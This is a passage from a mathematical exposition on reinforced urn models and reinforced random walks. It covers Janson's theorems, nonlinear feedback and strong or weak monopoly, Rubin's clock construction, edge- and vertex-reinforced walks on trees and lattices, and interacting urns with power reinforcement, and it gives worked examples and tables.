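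With three or more colours, λ₂ can be a complex number, in which case the ratio uses its real part. Suppose each draw adds four balls of the drawn colour and one of the next colour in the order red, green, blue, red. Some entries of this matrix are zero, but the theorem still applies because every colour can eventually give rise to every other. Each colour's share tends to one third. The eigenvalues are 5 and 3.5 ± 0.87i, so the ratio is 0.7 and the opening draws have a lasting effect on the imbalance. The imaginary part makes the lead pass from red to green to blue and back to red, so no colour stays ahead permanently. The urn grows about 180,000-fold between one change of leader and the next, and the early draws determine which colour leads at any given size.

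Pemantle wrote in 2007 that Janson's work had taken this approach more or less to completion. Janson's theorems cover any finite number of colours, and they allow the drawn ball to be removed and the numbers of added balls to be random. However, the distribution of the lasting imbalance above the threshold depends on the starting contents and still has no general formula. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) treats a single convergence theorem for every kind of replacement matrix as speculative.

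### Mixing in one direction

That later work deals with urns whose colours can be ordered so that a draw never adds balls of a colour earlier in the order than the one drawn. With two colours, suppose a red draw adds one red and one black ball, while a black draw adds one black ball. The drift of red's share x is negative and proportional to x², so the share falls to zero, but more and more slowly. The ratio of black to red balls grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of red balls. A large urn has to grow about 15,000-fold for red's share to fall from half to a tenth, and about 10^44-fold for it to fall from half to a hundredth.

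Red can keep a lasting share of the urn even if red draws also add black balls, as long as a red draw adds more red balls than a black draw adds black. For example, if a red draw adds three red balls and one black, and a black draw adds two black, red's share tends to one half. In general, let a red draw add δ red and γ black balls, and let a black draw add α black. If δ is greater than α, Janson gives red's limiting share as (δ − α)/(γ + δ − α). Otherwise, red's share tends to zero.

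### Unequal additions without mixing

Now suppose each draw adds balls only of the drawn colour, *a* of them for red and *b* for black, with *a* > *b*. The drift in red's share *x* is proportional to (*a* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*). This is positive whenever both colours are present, so red's share almost surely tends to 1, even if red starts far behind.

The alarm clocks can also be used to work out how fast black's share falls. Red and black now grow as two independent populations, red like e^(at) and black like e^(bt). If R and B are the numbers of red and black balls, R/B^(a/b) therefore settles at a random positive value. Once red makes up nearly all of an urn of N balls, black has about N^(b/a) of them, so its share falls like N^(b/a − 1), even though the urn never stops gaining black balls. With a = 11 and b = 10, black's share halves each time the urn grows by a factor of 2^11, or about 2,000.

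A favoured colour can spend a very long time behind. Suppose bad luck leaves red with 1% of a large urn in which a red draw adds eleven balls and a black draw ten. For red to draw level, the urn has to grow about 10^20-fold. In this model, a colour's advantage of 10% per draw guarantees that it will win in the end but does little to protect it from an unlucky start. (The outcome is different when the feedback is more than proportional, because a better option can then lose permanently.)

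The early draws cannot change the limit, but they multiply the number of black balls by a lasting random factor, which can vary enormously. Suppose an urn starts with one ball of each colour, and each red draw adds two red balls while each black draw adds one black ball. After n draws, the number of black balls is about √n times a random constant, and Janson shows that the average of this constant is infinite. As in the ordinary urn, the first k draws are all black with probability 1/(k + 1), and such a start multiplies the later number of black balls by roughly k. Long runs of this kind are rare, but they add enough black balls to make the average infinite.

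The equality between colours only has to hold on average. If a red draw adds ten balls and a black draw adds either none or twenty with equal probability, both populations grow at the same average rate. The share still has a random limit, but it no longer follows the beta distribution of the ordinary urn.

### Four nearly identical urns

Changing even one ball in a thousand replaces the Pólya urn's random limit with a fixed one. The last column of the table shows how much the urn must grow for the drift to move red's share by five percentage points, starting from 60% in a large urn.

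| A red draw adds | A black draw adds | Limit of red's share | Growth for a five-point change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 red | 1,000 black | random | no drift |
| 1,000 red, 1 black | 1,000 black, 1 red | 1/2 | 5 × 10^150 |
| 1,000 red, 1 black | 1,000 black | 0 | 7 × 10^65 |
| 1,001 red | 1,000 black | 1 | 6 × 10^92 |

If each urn starts with 1,000 balls of each colour and runs for a million draws, the four urns give almost indistinguishable results. Red's share is spread nearly evenly between 0 and 1 across runs, and within each run it has practically stopped changing.

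## Reinforcement stronger than proportional: when one colour takes every later draw

In the urns of the last section, every ball has the same chance in the draw, and only the additions vary. Now let each draw add one ball of the drawn colour, but give a colour with k balls a weight F(k) in the draw. If the urn holds R red and B black balls, the next draw is red with probability

F(R)/(F(R) + F(B)).

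F is called the feedback function. F(k) = k gives the Pólya urn. With F(k) = k², a colour with twice as many balls as another is four times as likely to gain the next ball.

When F(k) = k^β, the chances depend only on the shares, and the urn function is f(x) = x^β/(x^β + (1 − x)^β). Its slope at one half is β, so when β is above 1 the even split is unstable and one colour's share tends to 1. This doesn't settle whether the losing colour keeps gaining balls forever. For a function such as F(k) = k log k, the chance of red approaches red's share as the urn grows. The limiting drift is therefore zero everywhere, as in the Pólya urn, and can't be used to determine even whether one colour's share tends to 1. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, settle both questions with a construction due to Herman Rubin.

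### One clock for each colour

Rubin's construction gives each colour a single alarm clock, instead of one for every ball as in the last section. Each time a colour's clock rings, the colour gains a ball. When a colour has k balls, the wait until its next ring has an exponential distribution with rate F(k), so the chance that the wait exceeds t is e^(−F(k)t) and the average wait is 1/F(k). All the waits are independent.

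Oliveira's *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* explains why the order of the rings reproduces the urn. If the waits for red and black are independent and exponential with rates F(R) and F(B), red's clock rings first with probability F(R)/(F(R) + F(B)), which is the chance of drawing red. Exponential waits also have no memory, so if red's clock rings first, the rest of black's wait has the same distribution as a new wait. After every ring, both clocks therefore behave as if they had just started with the current numbers of balls, and the next ring is red or black with the same probabilities as the next draw.

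Each colour again has its own clock, as in the last section, so the colours grow independently. If red starts with a balls, its total waiting time averages 1/F(a) + 1/F(a + 1) + …. If this sum is finite, red almost surely gains infinitely many balls by some finite, random time; otherwise, it almost surely gains only finitely many in any finite time. For F(k) = k² and one starting ball, the average total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64.

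Suppose red's clock finishes at time 1.2 and black's at time 1.5. By time 1.2, red has gained infinitely many balls and black only finitely many. The urn's draws are the rings in order, so they all happen before time 1.2. Black's later rings, which Oliveira calls "ghost events", never become draws, so from some draw onwards every ball is red. The two finishing times have continuous distributions, so they almost surely differ, and one colour eventually takes every draw.

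Gottfried and Grosskinsky call it a strong monopoly when one colour takes every later draw. In a weak monopoly, one colour's share tends to 1, but other colours may still gain balls forever. A strong monopoly is certain if the sum of 1/F(k) is finite and impossible if it is infinite. When F(k) = k^β, the sum is finite exactly when β is above 1. The starting contents affect which colour wins, but not whether a strong monopoly occurs.

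### A run with squares

Take F(k) = k² and start with one ball of each colour. The colour drawn first then has two balls against one, so it takes the second draw with probability 4/5. If it does, it takes the third with probability 9/10, the fourth with probability 16/17, and so on. The chance that it takes every later draw is

4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … = 2π/sinh π ≈ 0.54,

where sinh π = (e^π − e^(−π))/2. In the Pólya urn, the corresponding chance is zero.

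In the other 46% of runs, the second colour gains at least one ball but seldom recovers. Comparing the two finishing times shows that the colour drawn first has an 88% chance of taking over. In the Pólya urn, it has a 75% chance of ending ahead.

An unbroken run like this is practically impossible if the urn starts with 1,000 balls of each colour, because each of the next few draws is nearly a fair coin toss. But with exponential feedback, F(k) = 2^k, one extra ball doubles a colour's weight whatever the size of the urn. After any tie, the colour that gains the next ball has a 42% chance of taking every draw after that. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that this chance approaches 100% in large urns if F grows so fast that F(k + 1)/F(k) increases without limit.

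### Just above and just below proportional

We can also use the clocks to see what happens when the sum of 1/F(k) is infinite. If we ignore the randomness of the waits, the number of balls of each colour grows according to dk/dt = F(k). The randomness leaves one clock ahead of the other by a random time U, and how much this lead affects the shares depends on how fast the numbers are growing.

With F(k) = k, the numbers grow like e^t. A head start of U multiplies the leader's number by e^U, so the ratio of red to black settles at a random value, as in the Pólya urn. With F(k) = k^0.75, the numbers grow only like t⁴. A head start of 1 matters at time 10 but hardly at all at time 1,000, so the shares become equal.

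With F(k) = k log k, the logarithm of a colour's ball count grows like e^t, so a head start multiplies that logarithm by a fixed factor. If the leader has M balls, the other colour has about M^c, where c is a random number below 1. The leader has a weak monopoly because the other colour's share tends to zero, but not a strong one because the other colour never stops gaining balls.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky illustrate the possibilities with F(k) = k(log k)^β, which needs at least two balls of each colour at the start because log 1 = 0. If β is negative, the colours end with equal shares. If β is 0, the shares have a random limit. If β is above 0 but no greater than 1, one colour gains only a weak monopoly, and if β is above 1, it gains a strong one. They found no earlier results on the long-run behaviour of urns with reinforcement this close to proportional.

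These urns would be hard to tell apart in practice. If an urn with F(k) = k log k holds 6,000 red and 4,000 black balls, the relation between M and M^c implies that red will not reach 90% until the urn holds about 3 × 10^20 balls.

With three or more colours, a weak monopoly produces a hierarchy. If we ignore every draw of the leading colour, the remaining draws are those of an urn with the same feedback function and one fewer colour. That urn has its own weak monopoly, so a second colour eventually makes up nearly all the balls that are not the leading colour.

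### When the leader stops changing

One colour stays ahead from some draw onwards if it reaches every sufficiently large number of balls before the other. The wait at k balls has variance 1/F(k)², so each k adds 2/F(k)² to the variance of the difference between the times at which red and black reach the same number. If the sum of 1/F(k)² is finite, this difference converges to a random value that is almost surely not zero, so one colour eventually takes a permanent lead. If the sum is infinite, the difference keeps changing sign and the colours keep overtaking each other.

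Konstantin and Raya Khanin proved this for powers in their work on nerve growth, and later authors extended it to any feedback function that stays above some positive constant. Iyer (2024), in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes*, removed that condition and allowed the weights to be random. Iyer's main results cover clocks whose waits are not exponential, for which the chance that one colour takes every later draw can lie strictly between 0 and 1. With exponential waits, that chance is always 0 or 1.

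*On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (2016) defines the duration of a contest as the time of the last tie and its intensity as the number of ties. For two equally good colours, duration and intensity are both almost surely finite exactly when the sum of 1/F(k)² is finite.

For powers, this sum is finite when β is above 1/2. So if β is between 1/2 and 1, one colour leads permanently even though the shares approach one half. The leader's margin in balls grows like n^β, where n is the number of draws, but its share's excess over one half shrinks like n^(β − 1). With β = 0.75, the urn has to grow 16-fold to halve that excess.

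| Feedback function | Limiting shares | Colours that gain balls forever | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| k² | 100% and 0% | one | permanent |
| k log k | 100% and 0% | both | permanent |
| k | random | both | permanent |
| k^0.75 | 50% and 50% | both | permanent |
| √k | 50% and 50% | both | changes forever |

A lead can last a long time even when it is bound to end. Oliveira, in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, starts with a large urn of t balls in which one colour has a fixed majority, say 60%, and studies when the other colour first overtakes it. For β below 1/2, this takes on the order of t^(1 + 1/(1 − 2β)) draws, which is t² for independent coin tosses (β = 0), t³ for β = 1/4 and t⁶ for β = 0.4. With β = 0.4, an urn that starts ten times as large therefore takes about a million times as many draws. At β = 1/2, the number of draws grows exponentially with t.

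### How predictable the winner is

Suppose F(k) = k² and the urn starts with 1,013 red and 987 black balls. To get from 987 to 1,013 balls, black must go through 26 waits that red skips. Each averages about one millionth of a time unit, so red has a head start of about 0.000026. Because the remaining waits are random, the difference between the two finishing times has a standard deviation of almost the same size. Red therefore wins unless the remaining waits favour black by more than about one standard deviation, so red's probability of winning is about 0.84.

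Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote the general theorem behind this calculation, by Michael Mitzenmacher, Oliveira and Joel Spencer. For F(k) = k^β and a start of N + d balls against N − d, the larger colour wins with a probability that approaches

Φ(d√(4β − 2)/√N)

in large urns, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Oliveira extended this kind of result to exponents between 1/2 and 1, for which winning means ending up permanently ahead. The same start of 1,013 against 987 gives the larger colour a chance of about 60% for β = 0.6, 72% for the Pólya urn and 90% for β = 3. Stronger feedback makes the winner easier to predict from a given lead, because it leaves less time for luck to reverse the lead.

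The lead needed for a given chance of winning grows only like the square root of the urn's size. In an urn of two million balls with F(k) = k², red needs just 50.02% of the balls to have the same 84% chance of winning. As in the Pólya urn, the chance that the trailing colour ever catches up is twice its chance of winning, so red has about a 68% chance of never being caught.

A larger lead is much less likely to be lost. In his work on the onset of dominance, Oliveira considers a large urn in which one colour has 52% of the balls. He proves that, for powers above 1 and many similar functions, the chance that this colour's share ever falls to 51% is at most e^(−n^γ), where n is the starting number of balls and γ is some positive constant.

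Oliveira also reports a result with Spencer, from *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, that covers only reinforcement by a power of a colour's count. If a colour starts with a fixed minority share, its chance of taking over falls exponentially with the urn's starting size. Doubling that size roughly squares the chance, so one in a thousand would become about one in a million.

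### How long the loser keeps gaining balls

A start from a few balls is another matter, since no colour has a clear lead yet. Here the time until one colour dominates varies enormously between runs. Oliveira shows that for F(k) = k^β with β above 1, the chance that the losing colour ends with more than n balls is about

c × n^(1 − β)/(β − 1)

for large n, where c depends on β and the starting contents.

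This power law follows from the clocks. The loser can get beyond n balls only if it reaches n soon after the leader does, before the leader's clock finishes. When the leader reaches n, its clock has about n^(1 − β)/(β − 1) left to run. Small gaps between the times the two colours reach n are all about equally likely, so the chance that the loser gets there in time is proportional to the time left.

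For F(k) = k² and one ball of each colour, c is 0.76. The losing colour never gains a ball in 54% of runs, but it ends with more than 100 balls in about 0.8% and more than 1,000 in about 0.08%. These large counts are rare, but frequent enough to make the losing colour's average final count infinite.

Oliveira also finds that the chance of the loser still holding a given fraction of the urn at n balls follows a power law with the same exponent. With squares, the loser has at least a tenth of the balls in about 0.7% of runs when the urn reaches 1,000 balls. With β = 1.1, the urn has to grow about a thousandfold for this chance to halve.

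The contest less often remains open, meaning that the lead is still of order √n and chance could easily overturn it. The probability of this falls like n^(1/2 − β), or n^(−1.5) for squares. A hundredfold increase in n therefore divides this probability by 1,000, but divides the chance of a sizeable losing share by only 100.

### Colours of unequal merit

So far the colours have differed only in their numbers of balls. Suppose each colour i also has a merit α_i, so that its weight is α_i F(k) when it has k balls. A colour with twice the merit of another is twice as likely to gain the next ball when their numbers are equal, and its clock runs twice as fast.

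If both clocks run forever, the faster one gets further and further ahead. With F(k) = k, the better colour's share tends to 1 from any start, as does the share of a colour with larger additions in the linear urn. With F(k) = k log k, chance decides which colour gets the weak monopoly if the two have equal merit, but the better colour is certain to get it if their merits differ at all.

When the sum of 1/F(k) is finite, the clocks finish, so merit has only a limited time to take effect and the worse colour can win for good. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that every colour then has a positive chance of a strong monopoly. With F(k) = k², merits of 2 and 1, and one ball of each colour at the start, the worse colour takes over in about 20% of runs, and in half of those it takes every draw from the first.

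In large urns the starting shares almost completely determine the winner. For F(k) = k^β with β above 1, the colour with the largest α_i x_i^(β − 1) wins, where α_i is its merit and x_i its starting share. When β = 2, a colour with twice the merit of its only rival wins if it starts with more than a third of the balls. If its merit is only 10% higher, it needs more than 47.6%. In urn models, an inferior technology can take over a market only if the feedback is strong enough to stop the better one from catching up.

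When feedback is weaker than proportional, every colour's share settles at a fixed positive value. For F(k) = k^β with β below 1, these shares are proportional to α_i^(1/(1 − β)), whatever the urn's starting contents. The table shows the outcome when one colour has twice the merit of the other.

| Feedback function | Outcome for the better colour |
|---|---|
| constant | settles at 67% |
| √k | settles at 80% |
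| k^0.9 | settles at 99.9% |
| k or k log k | share always tends to 1 |
| k^1.5 | takes over a large urn if it starts above 20% |
| k² | takes over a large urn if it starts above 33% |
| k³ | takes over a large urn if it starts above 41% |
| 2^k | takes over a large urn if it starts above 50% |

Merit has the most effect when feedback is close to proportional. Weaker feedback leaves the worse colour a lasting share, and stronger feedback makes the starting numbers matter more. With exponential feedback, whichever colour starts with more balls takes over a large urn, and a fixed difference in merit has no effect in the limit. When F(k) = 2^k, for example, doubling a colour's merit has exactly the same effect as starting with one more ball of that colour.

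Reinforcement just above proportional is an exception. With F(k) = k(log k)², the clocks do finish, and the worse colour can win from a small start. But its chance of winning tends to zero as the starting urn gets larger, even if it begins with 99% of the balls.

Colours can also have different feedback functions. If red has weight k and black has weight k², only black's clock finishes, so black takes every draw from some point on, even if it starts with one ball against a million red. If both clocks finish, the colour with the steeper function can still make up for a large deficit. A colour with weight k² and a million balls needs about one millionth of a time unit to finish. A colour with weight k³ needs the same time starting from only 707 balls, so in urns this large it very probably wins if it starts with well over 707.

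### Several balls added at once

Rubin's construction depends on updating the weights after every ball. If balls instead arrive in batches, and each ball's colour is drawn independently using the weights from before the batch, then each clock's speed has to stay fixed until the batch is complete. The time of completion depends on both clocks, so the clocks are no longer independent and the proof fails.

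Schapira (2026), in *Vertex reinforced branching random walks and generalized time-dependent Pólya urns*, proves that the criterion still holds if the batches never exceed some fixed size and F never decreases. One colour almost surely takes every later ball if the sum of 1/F(k) is finite, and almost surely neither does if the sum is infinite.

Schapira's proof modifies the clocks so that they keep their speeds during a batch. Suppose no batch has more than K balls and red makes up at least half the urn. There is a small but fixed chance that the next K batches are entirely red. Red's lead is then large enough to make up for the delay in updating the weights, and its clock has at least an even chance of finishing first. So at every stage, whatever the earlier draws were, the leading colour has at least a fixed chance of taking every ball from some point on. Because this lower bound always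 holds, one colour almost surely takes over.

If the batches keep growing, the losing colour may continue to gain balls. With F(k) = k² and an urn of 1,000 balls, one of them black, each new ball is black with a probability of about one in a million. Black will almost certainly gain nothing in a batch of a hundred balls, but it gains one ball on average in a batch of a million. Black can therefore keep gaining balls forever if the size of each batch is about the square of the number of balls already in the urn.

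Sidorova located this boundary for F(k) = k^β with β above 1. If the batches grow regularly, one colour's share tends to 1 however fast they grow. Whether there is also a strong monopoly, in which one colour takes every ball from some batch onwards, depends on whether the logarithm of the urn's size after n batches grows more slowly or faster than β^n. When β = 2 and each batch raises the urn's size to the power 1.5, for example from 1,000 to about 32,000, a strong monopoly almost surely occurs. If each batch instead squares the urn's size, from 1,000 to a million and then to 10^12, both colours almost surely keep gaining balls forever.

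At the boundary, small differences in the batch sizes can determine whether a strong monopoly is possible. If the urn's size after n batches is b^n × e^(β^n), rounded down, a strong monopoly is impossible when b is 1 or less. When b is above 1, it happens in some runs but not others.

Schapira gives a more extreme example, in which a colour with k balls has weight F(k) = e^(e^k). The urn starts with one ball of each colour, and each new batch has size F(t), where t is the total number of balls added in earlier batches. If black has gained no balls, red has t + 1, so red's weight is much larger than the batch and black may never gain any. If black gains a single ball early on, red has at most t balls, so its weight is no larger than the batch and black almost surely keeps gaining balls forever.

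No complete criterion is known yet for growing batches and general feedback functions. Schapira suspects that one colour takes over whenever the batch sizes, each divided by the weight of half the urn before that batch, have a finite sum. Under that condition the modified clocks almost surely finish, but Schapira could not prove that only one colour gains balls forever. The usual comparison between the two clocks fails because, with batches, an earlier ring does not always make the later ones earlier.

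## Linked urns and random walks that reinforce their own paths

In the urns described so far, every draw adds to a single shared history. When reinforcement is spread over many places, each place has its own history, and an early chance event in one may or may not affect the others. The standard example is a random walk that is more likely to follow paths it has already taken.

Don Coppersmith and Persi Diaconis introduced the edge-reinforced random walk in 1986. A walker moves between the sites of a network along the edges that join them. Every edge starts with weight 1 and gains c each time the walker crosses it, in either direction. At each site, the walker picks an edge with probability proportional to its weight.

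On an infinite network, the main question is whether the walk is recurrent, meaning the walker returns to its starting site infinitely often, or transient, meaning it eventually leaves every finite region for good.

### A tree of independent urns

A tree is a network without loops. In an infinite binary tree, every site except the start has one edge leading back towards the start and two leading outwards. The walker first reaches a site along the back edge, which then has weight 1 + c, while the outward edges still have weight 1. A walker who leaves the site can return only by the same edge, which has gained 2c by then. The choices at the site are therefore draws from a three-colour Pólya urn that starts with 1 + c balls of one colour and 1 of each of the others, and gains 2c balls of the drawn colour after each draw. Events elsewhere affect when the next draw happens but not its probabilities,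 so the urns at different sites are independent.

By de Finetti's theorem, we can replace each urn with fixed probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The reinforced walk then behaves like a walk without memory on a tree where the odds at each junction are random but fixed. Pemantle used this in 1988 to prove that the walk on the binary tree is almost surely transient if c is below about 4.29 and almost surely recurrent if c is above it.

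The threshold is much higher than the average odds suggest. At a newly reached site, the next step leads back with probability (1 + c)/(3 + c), which exceeds 1/2 once c exceeds 1. If every junction had exactly these odds, the walker would then always return. But at c = 3, where the probability of stepping back is 2/3, the walker still escapes. This happens because the odds vary between junctions and the number of outward routes doubles at every level, so some routes pass through a long series of junctions that happen to favour them.

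To find the threshold, let A be the long-run probability of taking a given outward edge divided by that of taking the back edge. Multiplying these ratios along a route measures how easily the walker can reach its end. If the products for all 2^n routes of n steps have a sum that tends to zero as n grows, the walk is recurrent. It is enough for the sum of their t-th powers to tend to zero, for some t between 0 and 1. That sum averages about (2E[A^t])^n, where E[A^t] is the average of A^t. This average is smallest at t = 1/4, where it equals

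Γ(s + 1/4)² / (Γ(s)Γ(s + 1/2)), with s = 1/(2c).

It falls as c rises and reaches 1/2 at c ≈ 4.29. Above that value, the products shrink faster than the number of routes grows. On a line, each site has only one outward edge, so the number of routes doesn't grow and the walk is recurrent for every c.

On the binary tree, the walker's return also depends on the edge weights continuing to grow. If an edge gains weight only the first time the walker crosses it, the walk is transient no matter how large the gain is.

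### Networks with loops

On a triangle, the walker can leave a site by one edge and come back by the other, so the sites no longer have independent urns. Even so, a route's probability on any network depends only on where it starts and how often it crosses each edge. For example, with c = 1 and corners A, B and C, the route A-B-A-B-C-A has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/60. The route A-B-C-A-B-A crosses each edge the same number of times, and its probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3/5, which is also 1/60.

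This is a weaker form of exchangeability, and it leads to a similar theorem. Coppersmith and Diaconis showed that on a finite network the walk is a mixture of ordinary Markov chains, which are walks whose probabilities at each site never change. Picking suitable random edge weights at the start, and then keeping them fixed, would produce the same routes with the same probabilities. Each edge's share of the crossings converges to a random limit, and Coppersmith and Diaconis found a formula for the joint density of these limits. According to Pemantle, they never wrote the calculation down, and it remained unavailable until Keane and Rolles published a more general proof.

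### Return on the integer lattice

Diaconis asked whether the reinforced walk returns to its start on the integer lattice, where sites have whole-number coordinates and edges connect nearest neighbours. Pólya proved in 1921 that the walk without reinforcement is recurrent in one and two dimensions and transient in three or more. With reinforcement, the question was still open when Pemantle wrote his survey in 2007.

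Later work mostly fixes c at 1 and gives every edge the same initial weight a. Only the ratio of c to a matters, so a small a means strong reinforcement. In 2012, Sabot and Tarrès, and separately Angel, Crawford and Kozma, proved that the walk is recurrent in every dimension if a is small enough. The walker then spends a positive, random share of the time at each site. In *Transience of Edge-Reinforced Random Walk* (2014), Disertori, Sabot and Tarrès proved that the walk is transient in three or more dimensions if a is large enough.

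Sabot and Tarrès's method relates the walk to a continuous-time process that jumps to a neighbouring site at a rate that increases with the time it has already spent at that site. The method then relates that process to a model from quantum physics, for which mathematicians already had the necessary estimates.

Sabot and Zeng (2015), in *A random Schrödinger operator associated with the Vertex Reinforced Jump Process*, settled the two-dimensional case by proving that the walk is recurrent for every a. Merkl and Rolles had already shown that the random fixed weights in the mixture tend to shrink with distance from the start, at least as fast as some power of the distance, but that power could be too small to prove recurrence. Sabot and Zeng assigned a random number to each site. These numbers are all zero if the walk is recurrent and all positive if it is transient, and they have the same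 distribution at every site. If the walk were transient, the weights therefore could not shrink with distance, which contradicts Merkl and Rolles's result.

In each dimension from three up, the walk switches from recurrent to transient at a single threshold as a increases. Poudevigne-Auboiron (2019) proved this in *Monotonicity and phase transition for the VRJP and the ERRW* by showing that larger initial weights can never make recurrence more likely, although the theorem does not give the threshold's value. Reinforcement can make a transient walk recurrent, but Poudevigne-Auboiron also proved that it can't do the reverse. If a walk with fixed edge weights is recurrent on a network, so is the reinforced walk that starts with those weights.

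When reinforcement is weak enough in three or more dimensions, the walker's distance from the start after n steps is typically of order √n, as it is without reinforcement. Sabot and Zeng proved this as part of a central limit theorem.

### When one edge takes every later step

Now suppose an edge has weight F(k), where k is one plus the number of times the walker has crossed it. On a line, Burgess Davis proved in 1990 that if the sum of 1/F(k) is finite, the walker almost surely ends up going back and forth along a single edge. If the sum is infinite, the walker visits every site infinitely often. The same condition determines whether an urn has strong monopoly, and Davis's proof uses Rubin's clocks. With F(k) = k², the walker never leaves the first edge it crosses in about 54% of runs. This is also the probability that the first colour drawn from the corresponding urn takes every later draw.

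Thomas Sellke extended the single-edge result to lattices of any dimension. His argument works only on networks whose sites can be coloured black and white so that every step changes colour. This is impossible if the network contains a loop with an odd number of edges, such as a triangle, which *Edge-reinforced branching random walk on a triangle* (2025) describes as a crucial case. Vlada Limic proved in 2003 that the walker also ends up on one edge of a triangle when F is a power above 1, and then extended the result with Tarrès to a much wider class of functions.

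### Reinforcing sites instead of edges

In the vertex-reinforced walk, the walker chooses between neighbouring sites with probability proportional to one plus the number of earlier visits to each. The rule closely resembles linear edge reinforcement, but on a line the outcome is very different. Tarrès proved in 2004 that the walker almost surely ends up visiting only five consecutive sites. It spends half its time at the middle site and splits the other half in random proportions between the two sites next to it. It keeps returning to the outer two sites, but more and more rarely.

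To see why there are five sites, suppose that after n steps the middle site has had n/2 visits and its right-hand neighbour un/2, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Let Z be the number of visits to the outer site on the right. From the neighbour, the walker steps outwards with probability about Z/(n/2), so Z grows by about uZ/n per step. Z therefore grows like n^u, which increases without limit but becomes negligible compared with n.

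The site beyond the outer site has weight 1 if the walker has never visited it, while the neighbour on the inner side has weight about un/2. Each visit to the outer site therefore leads further out with probability about 2/(un). These visits happen at a rate proportional to n^(u − 1), so the expected number of steps beyond the outer site is proportional to the sum of n^(u − 2), which is finite. The walker therefore eventually stops stepping beyond the outer site.

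The edge-reinforced walk doesn't get trapped this way because inward and outward trips add the same weight to the edges they use. The choice at each site is then an ordinary Pólya urn, and both directions keep a positive share. With vertex reinforcement, a walker who steps inwards to the middle site may visit it several times, by way of its other neighbour, before coming back. An inward trip adds 1/u visits to the middle site on average, while an outward trip adds only one to the outer site. The choice is therefore like an urn with unequal additions, where the weaker colour has about N^(b/a) of the N balls. Here b/a is u, which again gives n^u.

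Weaker reinforcement can prevent this trapping. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z with sub-square-root weights is recurrent* (2014) shows that the walk on a line is recurrent if a site's weight grows more slowly than the square root of its number of visits.

The lasting effect of early steps also depends on the shape of the network. On a triangle, the vertex-reinforced walker's share of time at each corner tends to 1/3, so the early steps have no lasting effect on these shares. The edge-reinforced walker's shares still tend to random limits on the same triangle.

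Hans Othmer and Angela Stevens used a vertex-reinforced walk on a two-dimensional lattice to model myxobacteria, which leave slime that makes later travel easier. In their simulations with weak linear reinforcement, a bacterium did not stay in any fixed region. Pemantle argues from later theorems by Stanislav Volkov that the bacterium must eventually become trapped, but that this happens too slowly for the simulations to show. The bacterium can end up spending almost all its time on a square of four sites or on a cross of five.

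### Two urns that share some of their draws

Reinforcement can also be spread over several urns that share part of their history, as in Launay's *Generalized Interacting Urn Models* (2012). In the two-urn version, each urn gains one ball at every step. With probability p, the ball's colour is drawn using the combined contents of both urns, and otherwise using the urn's own contents.

Qin (2023), in *Interacting urn models with strong reinforcement*, proved that with linear feedback and any p above zero, the red shares of the two urns almost surely converge to the same random limit, which is never 0 or 1. The drift shrinks the gap between them roughly in proportion to N^(−p), where N is the size of each urn. With p = 10%, the urns must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the gap, so they can look independent for a long time.

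In larger networks with linear reinforcement, a single member who sometimes does the opposite of what its neighbours suggest can give the whole network a fixed limit instead of a random common one. Dahiya, Kaur and Sahasrabudhe (2026) show this in *Interacting Stochastic Systems with Agent-Based Sampling and Connection-Based Reinforcement*. They assume, among other things, that influence can travel from every member to every other and that the network has a loop of odd length.

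With power feedback, where F(k) = k^α and α is above 1, the two urns can permanently favour different colours. Launay proved that if p = 1, one colour eventually takes every draw in both urns, and conjectured the same for every p above zero. Qin disproved this by showing that for small p there is a positive chance that the urns keep different majority colours.

With squares, we can work out what such a split looks like. Suppose red's share is x in one urn and 1 − x in the other. The combined contents are then evenly divided, so a pooled draw is red with probability 1/2. Red's share in the first urn can last only if

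x = (1 − p)x²/(x² + (1 − x)²) + p/2.

Apart from the even split, the solutions are x = (1 ± √(1 − 2p))/2. With p = 10%, red can make up about 94.7% of one urn and 5.3% of the other.

The split must also be stable under small disturbances. If red's share rises slightly in both urns, the chance that the next ball is red rises by 2p + p/(1 − p) times that amount. The 2p comes from the pooled draws and the rest from the urns' own contents. As with the slope of f in a single urn, the split is stable if this multiplier is below 1 and unstable if above 1. The multiplier equals 1 when p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 29.3%.

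| Chance of a pooled draw | Majority share in each urn | Multiplier | Can the split last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.4% | 0.15 | yes |
| 20% | 88.7% | 0.65 | yes |
| 40% | 72.4% | 1.47 | no |

This calculation covers only splits in which the urns mirror each other. Other splits might have remained stable at a higher p, or appeared only there, so it was unclear whether each exponent had a single threshold. Xia (2026), in *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement*, proved that each exponent does have a single threshold by reducing the search for unequal splits to the sign of one function. If a stable split exists at some p, one also exists at every smaller p. Below the threshold, the urns may end up with different majorities or with the same colour dominating both. Above it, one colour almost surely dominates both urns and is eventually the only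 colour drawn. For squares, Xia's criterion gives the same 29.3% threshold as the mirrored calculation.

Raising the exponent has two opposing effects on the threshold. Stronger feedback helps each urn hold on to its own majority, which raises the threshold, but it also makes pooled draws more sensitive to a small imbalance between the colours, which helps one colour take over both urns and so lowers it. Xia found that the threshold is above 31% for an exponent of 2.5 and below 31% for an exponent of 3. For exponents just above 1, it is about 0.69 × (α − 1), so at α = 1.1 roughly 7% of pooled draws are enough to rule out a lasting split.

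Qin showed that the threshold approaches 50% for very large exponents, so it must rise again after 3. With exponential feedback, such as F(k) = 2^k, it is exactly 50%. To see why, suppose one urn gains only black balls, while the other gains red from its own draws and black from pooled ones. Black is ahead in the combined contents, so once the urns are large, pooled draws are almost always black. The second urn's black share therefore tends to p. If p is below 50%, red keeps its majority in that urn, and the urn's own draws continue to be red. If p is above 50%, black would overtake red there too, and the split could not last.

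## Learning by reinforcement in repeated choices and games

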